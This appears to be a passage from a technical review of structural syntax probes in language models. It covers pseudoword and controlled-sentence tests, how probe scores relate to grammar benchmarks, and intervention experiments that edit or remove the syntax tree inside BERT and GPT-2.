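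The paper also tested a "structural" version of the probe, which uses one matrix instead of separate ones for heads and dependents. It extracted at most 23 bits in English, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that earlier probes underestimated what attention can use. But this version scores pairs with an inner product, not a distance. The two are related by

$$-\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert^2=2\,(Bh_i)^\top(Bh_j)-\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2-\lVert Bh_j\rVert^2 .$$

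When the probe compares possible heads $j$ for word $i$, the term $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ is the same for all of them and drops out, but $\lVert Bh_j\rVert^2$ varies with $j$ and affects the comparison. A word with a long vector can therefore be chosen as the head of many words under an inner product, whereas under a distance it is far from most other words. For this reason, the 23 bits can't substitute for the score of Hewitt and Manning's probe.

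The table shows where researchers have applied each measure.

| Measure | Source | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over word identity | *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* | Tags, relations |
| Selectivity against gain | Zhu and Rudzicz | Tags |
| Conditional usable information | Hewitt and colleagues | Tags, relations, named entities, sentiment |
| Pareto curves | *Pareto Probing* | Tags, relations, whole trees |
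| Estimated mutual information | Hou and Sachan | Whole trees without link directions |
| Usable information | *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* | Whole trees |

None of these results is for the structural probe's own distances, and recent work hasn't filled that gap. *PolyPythias* (2025) calls its probes of tags and dependencies across fifty training runs information-theoretic, but it measures "information content" with a classification score, not in bits. Vigneaux and colleagues use entropy to measure how varied the heads of each relation are, not to score the probe. They suggest that this variety makes links harder to recover because attention has to point in many directions.

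The tree probability used for description length already converts predicted distances into bits, so the missing measurement needs few new methods. An experimenter could train one distance probe on positions and word identity and a second one on the same inputs plus BERT's embeddings, then report the difference in bits per sentence.

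## Testing the probe on invented words and controlled sentences

Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to a baseline, but the experimenter must choose the baseline's cues in advance. Another approach is to train the probe on ordinary text, then test it on sentences that have known trees but lack the usual cues. A probe that relied on those cues will score lower.

Invented words can replace the content words of *The small cat chased mice* to give *The plim dreb strunned gloaks*. The tree is the same, and an English speaker can work it out from *the*, the word order and the endings *-ed* and *-s*. General knowledge about cats and mice no longer helps, nor do memorized word pairs, but a probe that combines position and word class would still pass. Detecting such a probe requires sentences in which word order misleads, such as *The cat near the dogs chased mice*.

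### Invented words in a treebank

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes on invented words. They added regular English endings to pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning, and got 1,361 distinct forms. They then replaced words in the test portion of the English Web Treebank wherever they had a pseudoword of the same fine-grained class, such as plural noun or comparative adjective. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

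They trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on the treebank's ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The two probes use the same distance formula, but the perceptron probe is trained with a parser's loss. They scored the structural probe by DSpr and the perceptron probe by UUAS.

One of their baselines was the majority tree, the most typical tree for a sentence of a given length. To find it, the experimenter groups the training sentences by length, counts how often each pair of positions is linked, and takes the spanning tree with the highest total count. Suppose the only five-word training sentences were *The small cat chased mice*, *The cat chased small mice* and *The cat chased the mice*. All three link position 2 to 3 and position 4 to 5, and the last two also link 1 to 2 and 3 to 5. Those four links form the majority tree. It is correct for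 the last two sentences and gets half the links right in the first, while the chain gets three of four links right in each. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the chain for sentences of more than 40 words because they had too few examples of each length.

On the pseudoword sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that joined context-free fastText vectors to BERT's position vectors. The structural probe's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 DSpr for BERT, and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. GPT-2's DSpr was 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

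The paper reports that the structural probe's lead over the majority tree shrank by 53% and 77%. The majority tree ignores the words, so its score was the same on both test sets, and the structural probe's DSpr fell by only 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. The percentages are large because the probe's lead was small even on ordinary text.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes use meaning to predict syntax, and that researchers should not cite them as evidence about what syntactic information a model encodes. They add that even a near-perfect score would not be enough, because the probes predict simplified trees without directions or labels. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees of this kind, but about a billion if directions and labels are included.

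### Why the score might fall

They also warn that the fall may reflect a weakness of the probes rather than of the models. A probe trained on ordinary text can learn to rely on meaning, because meaning helps it predict the tree. The embeddings of a pseudoword sentence might still contain the tree in directions that the probe never learned to use.

The model itself may also handle pseudowords badly. Arps and colleagues, who probed for phrases, point out that a language model has probably never encountered pseudowords. A model usually splits an unknown word into several pieces. Hewitt and Manning averaged the pieces' vectors, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell kept only the first, so they often discarded the ending that marks a word as a plural or a verb. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for the first piece can't contain information about the ending. This may partly explain why GPT-2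 did worst.

Removing the meaning can also make a sentence ambiguous. For example, *The small cats chase mice* might become *The plim drebs strun gloaks*. This can be read with the original structure, where *drebs* is a plural noun and *strun* is the verb. But *-s* also marks verbs, so *drebs* could equally be the verb, as in *The cat chases small mice*. The two trees share only two of their four links, so a probe that recovered the second one perfectly would get a UUAS of 50%. Without human scores on the same sentences, there is no way to tell how much of the 15.4-point drop comes from such ambiguity.

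Training a second probe on pseudoword sentences would settle whether the first probe is to blame. If the second probe did much better on new pseudoword sentences, their embeddings must contain structure that the first probe missed. If it did no better, then no probe of this kind could read the tree from those embeddings. That result would not show whether the model uses meaning to handle ordinary sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wanted to train on pseudoword sentences but didn't have enough pseudowords.

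In the closest published experiment, Arps and colleagues (2022) replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with other real words and trained linear probes on the result. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, at predicting the type of the smallest phrase containing a given pair of words from RoBERTa.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Accuracy | Selectivity |
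|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 84.4 | 59.9 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary | 78.6 | 60.7 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 73.7 | 56.2 |

A probe trained mostly on nonsense lost only 5.8 points on ordinary sentences, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on learning from meaningful text. The table doesn't include ordinary training with nonsense test sentences, the combination that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested, so it can't show whether retraining helps. Arps and colleagues also found little overlap between the most important neurons for probes trained on ordinary text and those for probes trained on nonsense. This suggests that the two kinds of training lead probes to use different parts of the embedding.

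The second probe scored lower on nonsense than on ordinary sentences. According to the paper, this may be because the probe still uses meaning or because the altered sentences are ungrammatical. The second explanation is plausible because the method also replaced function words. In one example, *is* became *s* and *of* became *plus*.

### Real words in unlikely combinations

Better rules for choosing replacements make the drop much smaller. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, replaced only content words, in five languages. A replacement had to occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same word class and the same relations to its head and dependents, so a verb with an object could replace only another verb with an object. Further rules corrected details such as the choice between *a* and *an*.

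Native speakers rated 78% of a small English sample as grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that matched only word class and grammatical features. In French, the figures were 87% and 0%.

They then trained DepProbe on ordinary sentences. This probe combines a distance probe with a classifier that labels each word's relation to its head, so it can recover the direction of the links. The table gives the percentage of English words for which DepProbe found the right head.

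| Vectors | Ordinary | Nonsense | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
| Multilingual BERT, context-free layer | 45.6 | 42.1 | 3.5 |
| mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model | 58.9 | 53.4 | 5.5 |

BERT's lead over its own context-free layer barely changed, from 28.6 points to 28.3. This lead therefore depends very little on which words occur together. The drops were similar in German, French and Russian, but larger in Arabic, at 7.3 points for BERT and 12.6 for mGPT.

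This test is milder than the one with pseudowords. It replaced only 38% of all English words, and a replacement usually has a role that it also has elsewhere in the treebank. A noun that is often a subject still tends to be a subject, so the probe can still use what it has learned about individual words.

Matching replacements only by word class increased the drop for English from 3.8 points to 8.2. Some of the extra drop probably comes from ungrammatical sentences, such as those that give an object to a verb that can't take one. Pseudowords avoid this problem because a word like *strun* has no established usage with or without an object.

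### Sentences in which word order misleads

None of these replacements changes word order. Diego-Simón and colleagues instead generated 80,000 sentences from a small grammar, choosing structures that separate word order from syntax. They used the probes they had trained on the English Web Treebank, at layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Each structure can have one to three levels of nesting, and the table shows examples with two.

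| Structure | Example | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance from subject to verb, nouns in between |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth and distance, in opposite directions |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, with distance fixed |
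| Adverb fillers (no nesting) | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance, with no extra nouns |

Each sentence is scored on whether the probe's spanning tree links a subject to its verb. The paper compares the probes with a baseline that builds spanning trees from squared distances between the model's raw activations, without a trained matrix. The probe's lead over this baseline is what training $B$ contributed, though it doesn't show whether $B$ uncovered a tree or learned to build one.

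On ordinary text, the probes did far better than raw activations overall, but their accuracy fell as the two words got farther apart and as the head got deeper in the tree. For heads ten links below the root, the probes were about as accurate as the raw activations.

The generated sentences separate the effects of distance and nesting depth. With adverbs as filler, accuracy fell by about 40 points at a distance of just three words, although the sentence has only one noun that could be the subject. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb (*the fox protects*) are always next to each other, but accuracy on this link still fell as the nesting got deeper. The raw activations again did as well as the probes on this link, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the words being adjacent.

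Distance affects some kinds of link more than others. In newspaper text, Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on the link from a verb to a clause that completes it (*I think he needs cookies*) hardly changed with distance. Across 42 relations, however, doubling the typical distance lowered the share of recovered links by about 17 points. The researchers take the lower scores of relations with varied heads as a sign that the probe's success depends on particular words.

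Word predictability had little effect on the probes' accuracy in ordinary text. In sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the verb was more surprising and fell when the subject was more surprising. This helps explain why the studies that replaced words found drops of different sizes. Unlikely combinations of real words lowered BERT's score by about four points, so the much larger drop with pseudowords probably comes more from the words being unfamiliar, and from how the experimenters represented them, than from the sentences being nonsense. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, probes and scores.

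### Nouns that get in the way

People have no trouble with *The mouse by the cat moves*, but the probes tended to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*. Adding the correct link between *cat* and *mouse* would then close a loop, so the spanning tree leaves it out. Wrong trees outnumbered correct ones even with a single prepositional phrase. BERT-large had less trouble, possibly because it uses context from both directions. In Llama and Mistral, the vector for *mouse* can't contain information about *moves*, which comes later.

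Diego-Simón and colleagues also varied grammatical number when testing the Polar Probe, the variant that encodes relation types as directions. The probe was less accurate when the intervening noun matched the subject in number, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*, than when it didn't, as in *The mouse by the cats moves*. It also made more errors when the verb didn't agree with its subject.

These results show that the probe doesn't use only position, because *cat* and *cats* are in the same position. Information about number must therefore influence the probe's distances. But the embeddings don't need to encode a tree for this to happen. A noun's vector can encode that it is plural and a verb's vector that it is singular, and the matrix can learn to put mismatched words farther apart.

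In centre-embedded sentences with several subject-verb links, the probe recovers the inner links more often than the outer ones, even though they are deeper, because their words are closer together. In right-branching sentences, where every subject is next to its verb, accuracy is lowest in the middle of the sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this to people's memory for lists, which is best for the first and last items, but they consider the overall resemblance to human parsing superficial.

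They suggest several causes for the errors. Most links in the training treebank join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The model may also encode syntax non-linearly or incompletely. Adding the generated sentences to the training set would test the first explanation, but the probe could just learn the templates unless it were tested on structures absent from that set.

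### What a random-label control misses

A random-label control can't detect that a probe is simply linking every verb to the nearest noun. That rule doesn't help the probe predict random labels, so the probe still looks selective. Testing it on *The mouse by the cat moves* reveals the problem, because the probe links *moves* to *cat* instead of to its subject, *mouse*.

The results for phrases show that selectivity can miss a probe's reliance on meaning too. When Arps and colleagues replaced two thirds of the words in the training and test sentences, accuracy fell by 10.7 points but selectivity fell by only 3.7. On the task of marking where phrases begin and end, accuracy fell from 95.9 to 90.2 while selectivity rose from 16.9 to 20.5.

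Controlled sentences can't replace the control task. Generated sentences reuse a small set of common words, so a probe that has memorized facts about *cat* and *mouse* can use them there. Pseudowords remove those facts, but if the score drops, it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the loss of memorized words and how much to the loss of meaning. A control task on the same embeddings directly estimates how much the probe can memorize.

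### Building a test set

The main decision is how to replace the original words, because each method leaves some cues in. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles content words among positions with the same fine-grained class, which is easy to automate and preserves agreement between subjects and verbs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, hid each content word in turn and replaced it with one of BERT's 30 most likely predictions. They warn that a replacement verb can change the sentence's structure. The method also favours BERT in comparisons between models, because BERT's own predictions supply the replacements.

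| Replacement | Source | Cues that remain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords of the same class | *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* | Position, class, endings | Unfamiliar words, ambiguity |
| Real words of the same class | *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* | Position, class, word identity | Verbs with the wrong objects |
| Real words from the same syntactic context | Arps and colleagues | Position, class, a word's usual role | Many verbs stay unchanged |
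| BERT's guesses | Ravfogel and colleagues | Position, class, some meaning | Changed structure |
| Sentences from a grammar | Diego-Simón and colleagues | Depends on the templates | Small vocabulary, unnatural sentences |

For a structural probe, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Take sentences with known trees, and set aside separate replacement words for training and testing.
2. Replace content words only, keeping endings and correcting details such as *a* and *an*.
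3. Ask people to judge whether a sample is grammatical and to draw its trees, and remove types of sentences that allow more than one.
4. Represent words that the model splits into pieces in the same way in training and testing, preferably by averaging the pieces.
5. Score the chain, the majority tree, context-free vectors and an untrained network on the same sentences.
6. Train one probe on ordinary sentences and another on altered ones, and test each on both kinds.

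Pseudowords that resemble the words they replace make the comparison fairer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used the Wuggy generator to match each pseudoword to the original in length and in how common its letter combinations are. Few structural-probe studies include sentences with pseudowords. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which used the probes to trace how BERT builds trees from layer to layer, lists meaning as a cue it didn't fully control for and suggests Jabberwocky sentences for later work.

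Sentences written to a template need a different check because the experimenter assumes their trees instead of taking them from a treebank. Chen and Chin ran a parser on all 3,000 questions. In 98.8% of their triples, the tree distance between the embedded subject and its verb was the same in all three versions.

In all 13 models, the probe put the embedded subject and verb closer together in *What did she think he ate?* than in *What did she see him eat?*, and farther apart in *What did she expect him to eat?*, although their tree distance is the same in all three questions. Chen and Chin attribute these differences to clause boundaries from a linguistic theory that the treebank's annotation doesn't represent. But *to* separates the two words in the last question, and *he ate* differs from *him eat* in the form of both words. Subjects like *he* often come right before a past-tense verb in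 the ordinary text used to train the probe, which could also explain the shorter distance. To rule out such cues, Chen and Chin ran a further experiment that changed the model's internal activations but not the words of the question.

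## Checking the recovered tree against the model's behaviour

The tests so far don't involve the model's own predictions, so they don't address Belinkov's concern that the network may never use the tree that a probe finds. Suppose layer 16 of BERT-large encodes the tree cleanly, and a structural probe recovers it, does badly on random labels and handles misleading sentences. The layers above might still choose between *moves* and *move* by checking whether the first noun is plural, and ignore the directions that encode the tree.

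A network could encode a syntax tree as a side effect, without using it. If each word's vector takes in information from the words it is linked to in the tree, linked words end up with similar vectors. The distances between vectors then follow the tree, whether or not any later layer uses those distances.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about how a model represents and uses a feature. A successful probe shows that the model's activations carry information about the feature. If damaging that information makes the model perform worse, the model was using it. If correcting it makes the model perform better, some of the model's errors came from representing the feature wrongly. UUAS and DSpr are probe scores, so they show only that the information is present. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. A simpler test is to check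 whether models with higher probe scores also do better on tests of grammar.

### Do higher probe scores go with better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* made this comparison for 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. It tested their grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 English test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* and *The prints of every vase aggravates Nina*. A model is correct on a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

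The researchers trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank: a structural probe of rank 256, an orthogonal probe, and a head-word probe that uses distances to choose each word's head. They subtracted each word's context-free vector from its contextual embedding to reduce the influence of word meaning. Then they applied each probe to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line to predict a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score.

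A model with better vectors in general might do well on both measures, so the researchers also trained a control probe on a target unrelated to syntax. This probe predicts the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which are the same in every context, whereas a control task has a random target. The probe uses only pairs of words with the same fine-grained part-of-speech tag, so it can't benefit from telling nouns from verbs. As a check, the researchers put 500 words into ten sentences each. After the control probe's projection, a word's vector barely varied from one sentence to the next.

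In the table, the slope is the change in BLiMP accuracy associated with a one-point change in probe score. Adjusted *R*² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains, corrected for chance.

| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
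| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

No syntax probe significantly predicted overall accuracy; only a control probe did. When 13 kinds of grammatical contrast were tested separately, the structural and orthogonal probes were significant only for anaphor agreement, the choice between words like *himself* and *herself*. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (adjusted *R*² of 0.30, against 0.27 for the structural probe on anaphors), so a single correlation of this kind is poor evidence that syntax is responsible. For subject-verb agreement, where a tree should help most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative.

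They also looked for the critical edge, the link a model would need to judge a particular pair of sentences. In the example above, it joins *prints* to *aggravate*. On three of four difficult test sets, for most models, either the probe found the edge or the model chose the right sentence, but not both, in about 40 to 60% of cases.

The disagreement rate would be more informative next to the rate expected from the two accuracies. If a probe finds 80% of the edges and a model gets 90% of the pairs right, independently of each other, they will disagree on 26% of sentences. If either succeeds half the time, independence predicts 50%. A rate between 40 and 60% is therefore what we would expect on hard test sets if the two successes were unrelated, but a weak relationship could also produce it.

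The researchers' conclusion that probing doesn't predict performance on grammar tests at all is too strong. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 across the 32 models, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. Several of the models belong to the same family, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Most also score high on BLiMP, and this narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect.

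A correlation across models is also indirect evidence about whether a model uses its tree. All 32 models might use their trees but differ on BLiMP because some know more about individual verbs. Or a correlation might appear because larger models have both better trees and better grammar, even if neither affects the other. The study covers only English and doesn't intervene on any model. It is good evidence against using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability, but it doesn't show whether a given model uses its tree.

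Some studies instead find a gap between probe accuracy and behaviour within a single model. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested sentences like *John told Mary to leave*, where Mary is to leave, and *John promised Mary to leave*, where John is. On paraphrases of the *promise* type, Qwen3-14B Instruct was right 58% of the time, while the best linear probe on its vectors was right every time. The benchmark has only 48 sentences across three languages, and the training set included translations of each held-out sentence. The probe's figure is also the best over all layers and several kinds of input, so it is optimistic, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

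*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) shows how control sentences can remove an apparent gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses. Its probe identified causative sentences with 97 to 100% accuracy, although the model didn't seem to use the causative distinction. But the probe did nearly as well, at 87.5 to 97.5%, on control sentences such as *The chef wanted the butter to melt*. It had mostly detected an embedded clause rather than the causative distinction.

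### Editing the tree inside BERT

A more direct test is to change the tree inside the network and see whether the network's predictions change to match. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) does this with sentences that have two valid trees. In one example, BERT fills the gap in *The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling*. *Was* fits if the woman saw the boy and a separate clause is about the dog, while *were* fits if the boy and the dog were both falling.

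They ran BERT-large up to a chosen layer and trained a probe on that layer's vectors. Then they froze the probe and adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. The remaining layers processed the altered vectors and predicted the missing word. They repeated this with the other tree and compared the predictions. Both edits start from the same vectors and use the same procedure, so general damage from editing is unlikely to push the two predictions in opposite directions.

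Edits made with a depth probe had no consistent effect on the model's predictions. Edits made with distance probes shifted the predictions as expected, and neural probes shifted them more than the linear one. With a three-layer neural probe, editing toward the plural tree made words like *were* more likely than editing toward the singular tree did, at every layer from 4 to 21. Results were similar at layers 5 to 19 for a second set of sentences, such as *When the dog scratched the vet … ran*, where the gap takes a noun or pronoun if the dog scratched the vet and an adverb if the vet ran.

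This is evidence that BERT uses something related to tree distance, but the edit may change more than the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a noun's grammatical number affects a probe's distances, so an edit towards the plural tree could make the dog's vector look more plural. BERT would then choose *were* without using a tree. The sentences about the vet are less open to this objection, since the choice between a pronoun and an adverb doesn't depend on number.

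The method failed on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Probes recovered trees well from this model, but the choice of layer affected the model's answers more than the choice of tree did. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model may not have learned to use the syntax the probes detected.

A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, showed that this conclusion was premature. If a network stores the same information twice, a probe can learn to use one copy while the later layers use the other. Editing through the probe then changes only the copy that the model does not use. Tucker and colleagues estimated that the first half of each BERT-base vector contains 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree, the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so the two halves contain largely the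 same information about depth.

To fix this, they applied dropout to the probe's input, which forces the probe to use every copy of the syntactic information. Edits made with these probes did change the question-answering model's answers in all three sets of ambiguous sentences, though two of the effects were small. Dropout also lowered the probes' syntax scores, so the probe that recovers the most links is not necessarily the best one for testing whether the model uses syntax.

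Editing the vectors at layer 4 towards the correct tree also improved the model's answers to questions like *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?*

The edits changed the probabilities of two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by less than 1%, which Tucker and colleagues take as evidence that these models don't use syntax. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both models gave the same answer to every ambiguous prompt, leaving little room for an edit to show an effect. However, one of the models scored only 50% on a separate set of sentences, so it had room to improve when given the correct trees, and it didn't.

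### Editing a model that reads from left to right

GPT-2 can't revise an earlier word's vector when a later word changes the sentence's structure. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) found in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* that a structural probe still works about as well on GPT-2 as on BERT, with a DSpr of 0.85 for both GPT-2 XL and BERT-base. In *Even though the band left the party went on*, the probe first links *party* to *left*. Once the model reads *went*, the probe places *went* closer to *party* than *left* is, and the spanning tree changes.

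A spanning tree can't represent a link to a word that hasn't appeared yet, and such links matter for predicting the next word. Eisape and colleagues therefore built three probes that choose parsing moves, such as linking two words or moving on to the next one. The first is geometric and makes a link more likely when the structural probe's distance between the two words is short. The second replaces that distance with a neural network applied to the two words' vectors. The last keeps no explicit record of the unfinished parse.

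One study edited GPT-2's vectors towards one reading before the model predicted the continuation. Edits through the neural probe shifted the predictions in the expected direction. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations that fit the new reading became about eight times more likely. The paper also gives this as 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be about twentyfold. Edits through the geometric probe and the probe without a parse record didn't shift the predictions as expected.

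For structural probes, the geometric probe's failure matters most. Eisape and colleagues trained their editing probes with dropout, so a redundant copy of the information in the model is less likely to explain the failure. Either GPT-2 doesn't act on tree distances, or a linear map doesn't capture the distances it acts on. Even when their edits worked, they describe the effects as small in absolute terms. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* also objects that the probe assumes a specific parsing mechanism that the model is unlikely to encode.

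### Structure that the labels don't contain

Chen and Chin instead looked for structure that a probe can't have learned from its labels. The tree distance between the embedded subject and verb is the same in their *think*, *see* and *expect* questions. But in all 13 models, the probe put the subject and verb closer together in the *think* questions than in the *see* questions, and farther apart in the *expect* questions. The shifts were mostly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a typical probe distance of 2 to 3.

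To check whether the meaning of the main verb was the cause, they compared *What did she expect he ate?* with *What did she expect him to eat?*. The distance was still longer in the version with *to* in every model. But in four of the 13 models, the distance for *he ate* was no longer shorter than in the baseline question with *see*, so part of the original shortening depended on verbs like *think*.

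In their causal test, the model reads *What did she expect him to eat?*, and they replace the vector for the main verb *expect* at an early layer with the vector for *think* from the matching question. The words stay the same, so any change in the probe's distances must come from the swap. According to the linguistic theory that Chen and Chin favour, a verb like *think* introduces an extra clause boundary. The swap should therefore increase the distance between *what* and the embedded subject and reduce the distance between the embedded subject and verb. The table shows how many models' distances changed as predicted.

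| Swap | *what* to embedded subject | Embedded subject to verb |
|---|---|---|
| *think* type into *expect* question | farther apart: 11 of 13 | closer: 10 of 13 |
| *expect* type into *think* question | closer: 11 of 13 | farther apart: 13 of 13 |

In eight models, all four distances moved in the predicted direction, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. Swapping in another verb of the same type mostly had much smaller effects, with no consistent direction. In five models, at least one distance moved the wrong way. Chen and Chin suggest that one of these, Qwen3-4B, may rely more on surface cues or clause length.

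The swap rules out *to* and the form of the pronoun as direct causes, because the question still contains both. It doesn't rule out patterns that the probe learned from its treebank, because the labels are the same across conditions only in the test questions. In Universal Dependencies, *him* in *She persuaded him to eat* is the object of *persuaded*, which puts it two links from *eat*. Chen and Chin removed *convince* and *require* from their materials because their parser also attached the following noun to the main verb. A probe trained on many such sentences could learn that a pronoun after this type of verb tends to be farther from the infinitive.

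The parser's distance between *what* and the embedded subject also varied within about a fifth of the triples, and the infinitive had the shorter path. A probe that had learned both annotation habits would produce the same opposite shifts, if the vectors for *him* and *eat* carry information about the preceding verb. Retraining the probe on a treebank without such infinitives would test this explanation.

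Whatever its source, the effect is on the probe's distances, not on the words the model predicts. Chen and Chin claim that the structure is causally active among the model's representations, but leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on it.

### Running a check with the right controls

Testing whether a model uses a particular link requires a behaviour that depends on that link. *When the dog scratched the vet … ran* works well for BERT because BERT has a vector for every word before it fills the gap. The tree distances from *vet* are 1 to *scratched* and 2 to *ran* if *the vet* is the object of *scratched*, and 2 and 1 if it is the subject of *ran*.

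For a linear structural probe, one vector changes this link. Write

$$v = B^\top B\,(h_{\text{scratched}} - h_{\text{ran}}).$$

Adding a vector $\delta$ to the embedding of *vet* changes the difference between its predicted distance to *ran* and its predicted distance to *scratched* by exactly $2v^\top\delta$. This difference must change from 1 to −1 to switch from the first reading to the second, so the smallest edit that does this is $\delta = -v/\lVert v\rVert^2$. Adding the same $\delta$ to *the* keeps the noun phrase together by preserving the predicted distance between *the* and *vet*. No one appears to have published this exact edit. It uses the structural probe itself instead of a neural substitute.

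The procedure is then:

1. Check that the unedited model gives both adverbs and nouns a reasonable probability in the gap, so that its answer can move.
2. Apply the edit at one layer, let the later layers run, and record the change in the log odds of an adverb against a noun.
3. Apply $-\delta$, which should move the odds the other way.
4. Repeat with control edits of the same length.
5. If nothing happens, retrain the probe with dropout and try again before concluding that the model ignores the link.

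*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random directions, scaled to the length of the real edit, as its control edits. This is a lenient control for a structural probe because much of a random vector can lie outside the row space of $B$. If $B$ has 64 rows and the vectors have 1,024 dimensions, on average only a sixteenth of a random vector's squared length lies in that space. A stricter control is a vector of equal length that lies within the row space and at right angles to $v$. It disturbs the probe's other distances as readily as the real edit does but leaves the chosen comparison unchanged.

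Another demanding control is to remove the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. *H-Probes* removed the directions found by its distance and depth probes from a model solving tree puzzles, and accuracy dropped by about as much as when the same number of principal components were removed. On grade-school maths problems, removing the distance probe's directions lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's score by 5.5 points, against 2.7 for random directions. Comparing the probe's directions only with random ones would overstate their importance.

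Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect on the output need their own version of a control task. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested such a method on pairs like *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators*. It swapped the part of the model's activations along one direction between the two sentences and measured whether the prediction changed from *is* to *are*. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the search method had an average log odds effect of 10.7, compared with 3.7 for a linear probe and 0.03 for a random direction. But the search method could also make the model produce arbitrary outputs. After adjusting for that, it scored 3.3 and the probe scored 4.2.

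Editing the tree can show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, but testing whether the model needs the tree requires removing it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a model's vectors, measures how much the model's word predictions change, and compares this with the change caused by removing the same number of random dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further check of whether performance recovers when the property is added back.

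Removing a single probe's directions isn't enough to test whether a model needs the information the probe finds. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction from small networks that track bracket depth or the parity of a string of bits, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy, so the size of any drop in the model's performance would not have shown whether it needed the information. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

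For a structural probe, the experimenter would delete all the directions that $B$ uses, fit a new $B$, and repeat until the UUAS is no better than an untrained network's. This can remove more than syntax. *Amnesic Probing* reports that adding dependency information back didn't fully restore word prediction, so the deletion had also removed other features. A model's loss of accuracy after such a deletion can therefore overstate how much the model relied on the tree.
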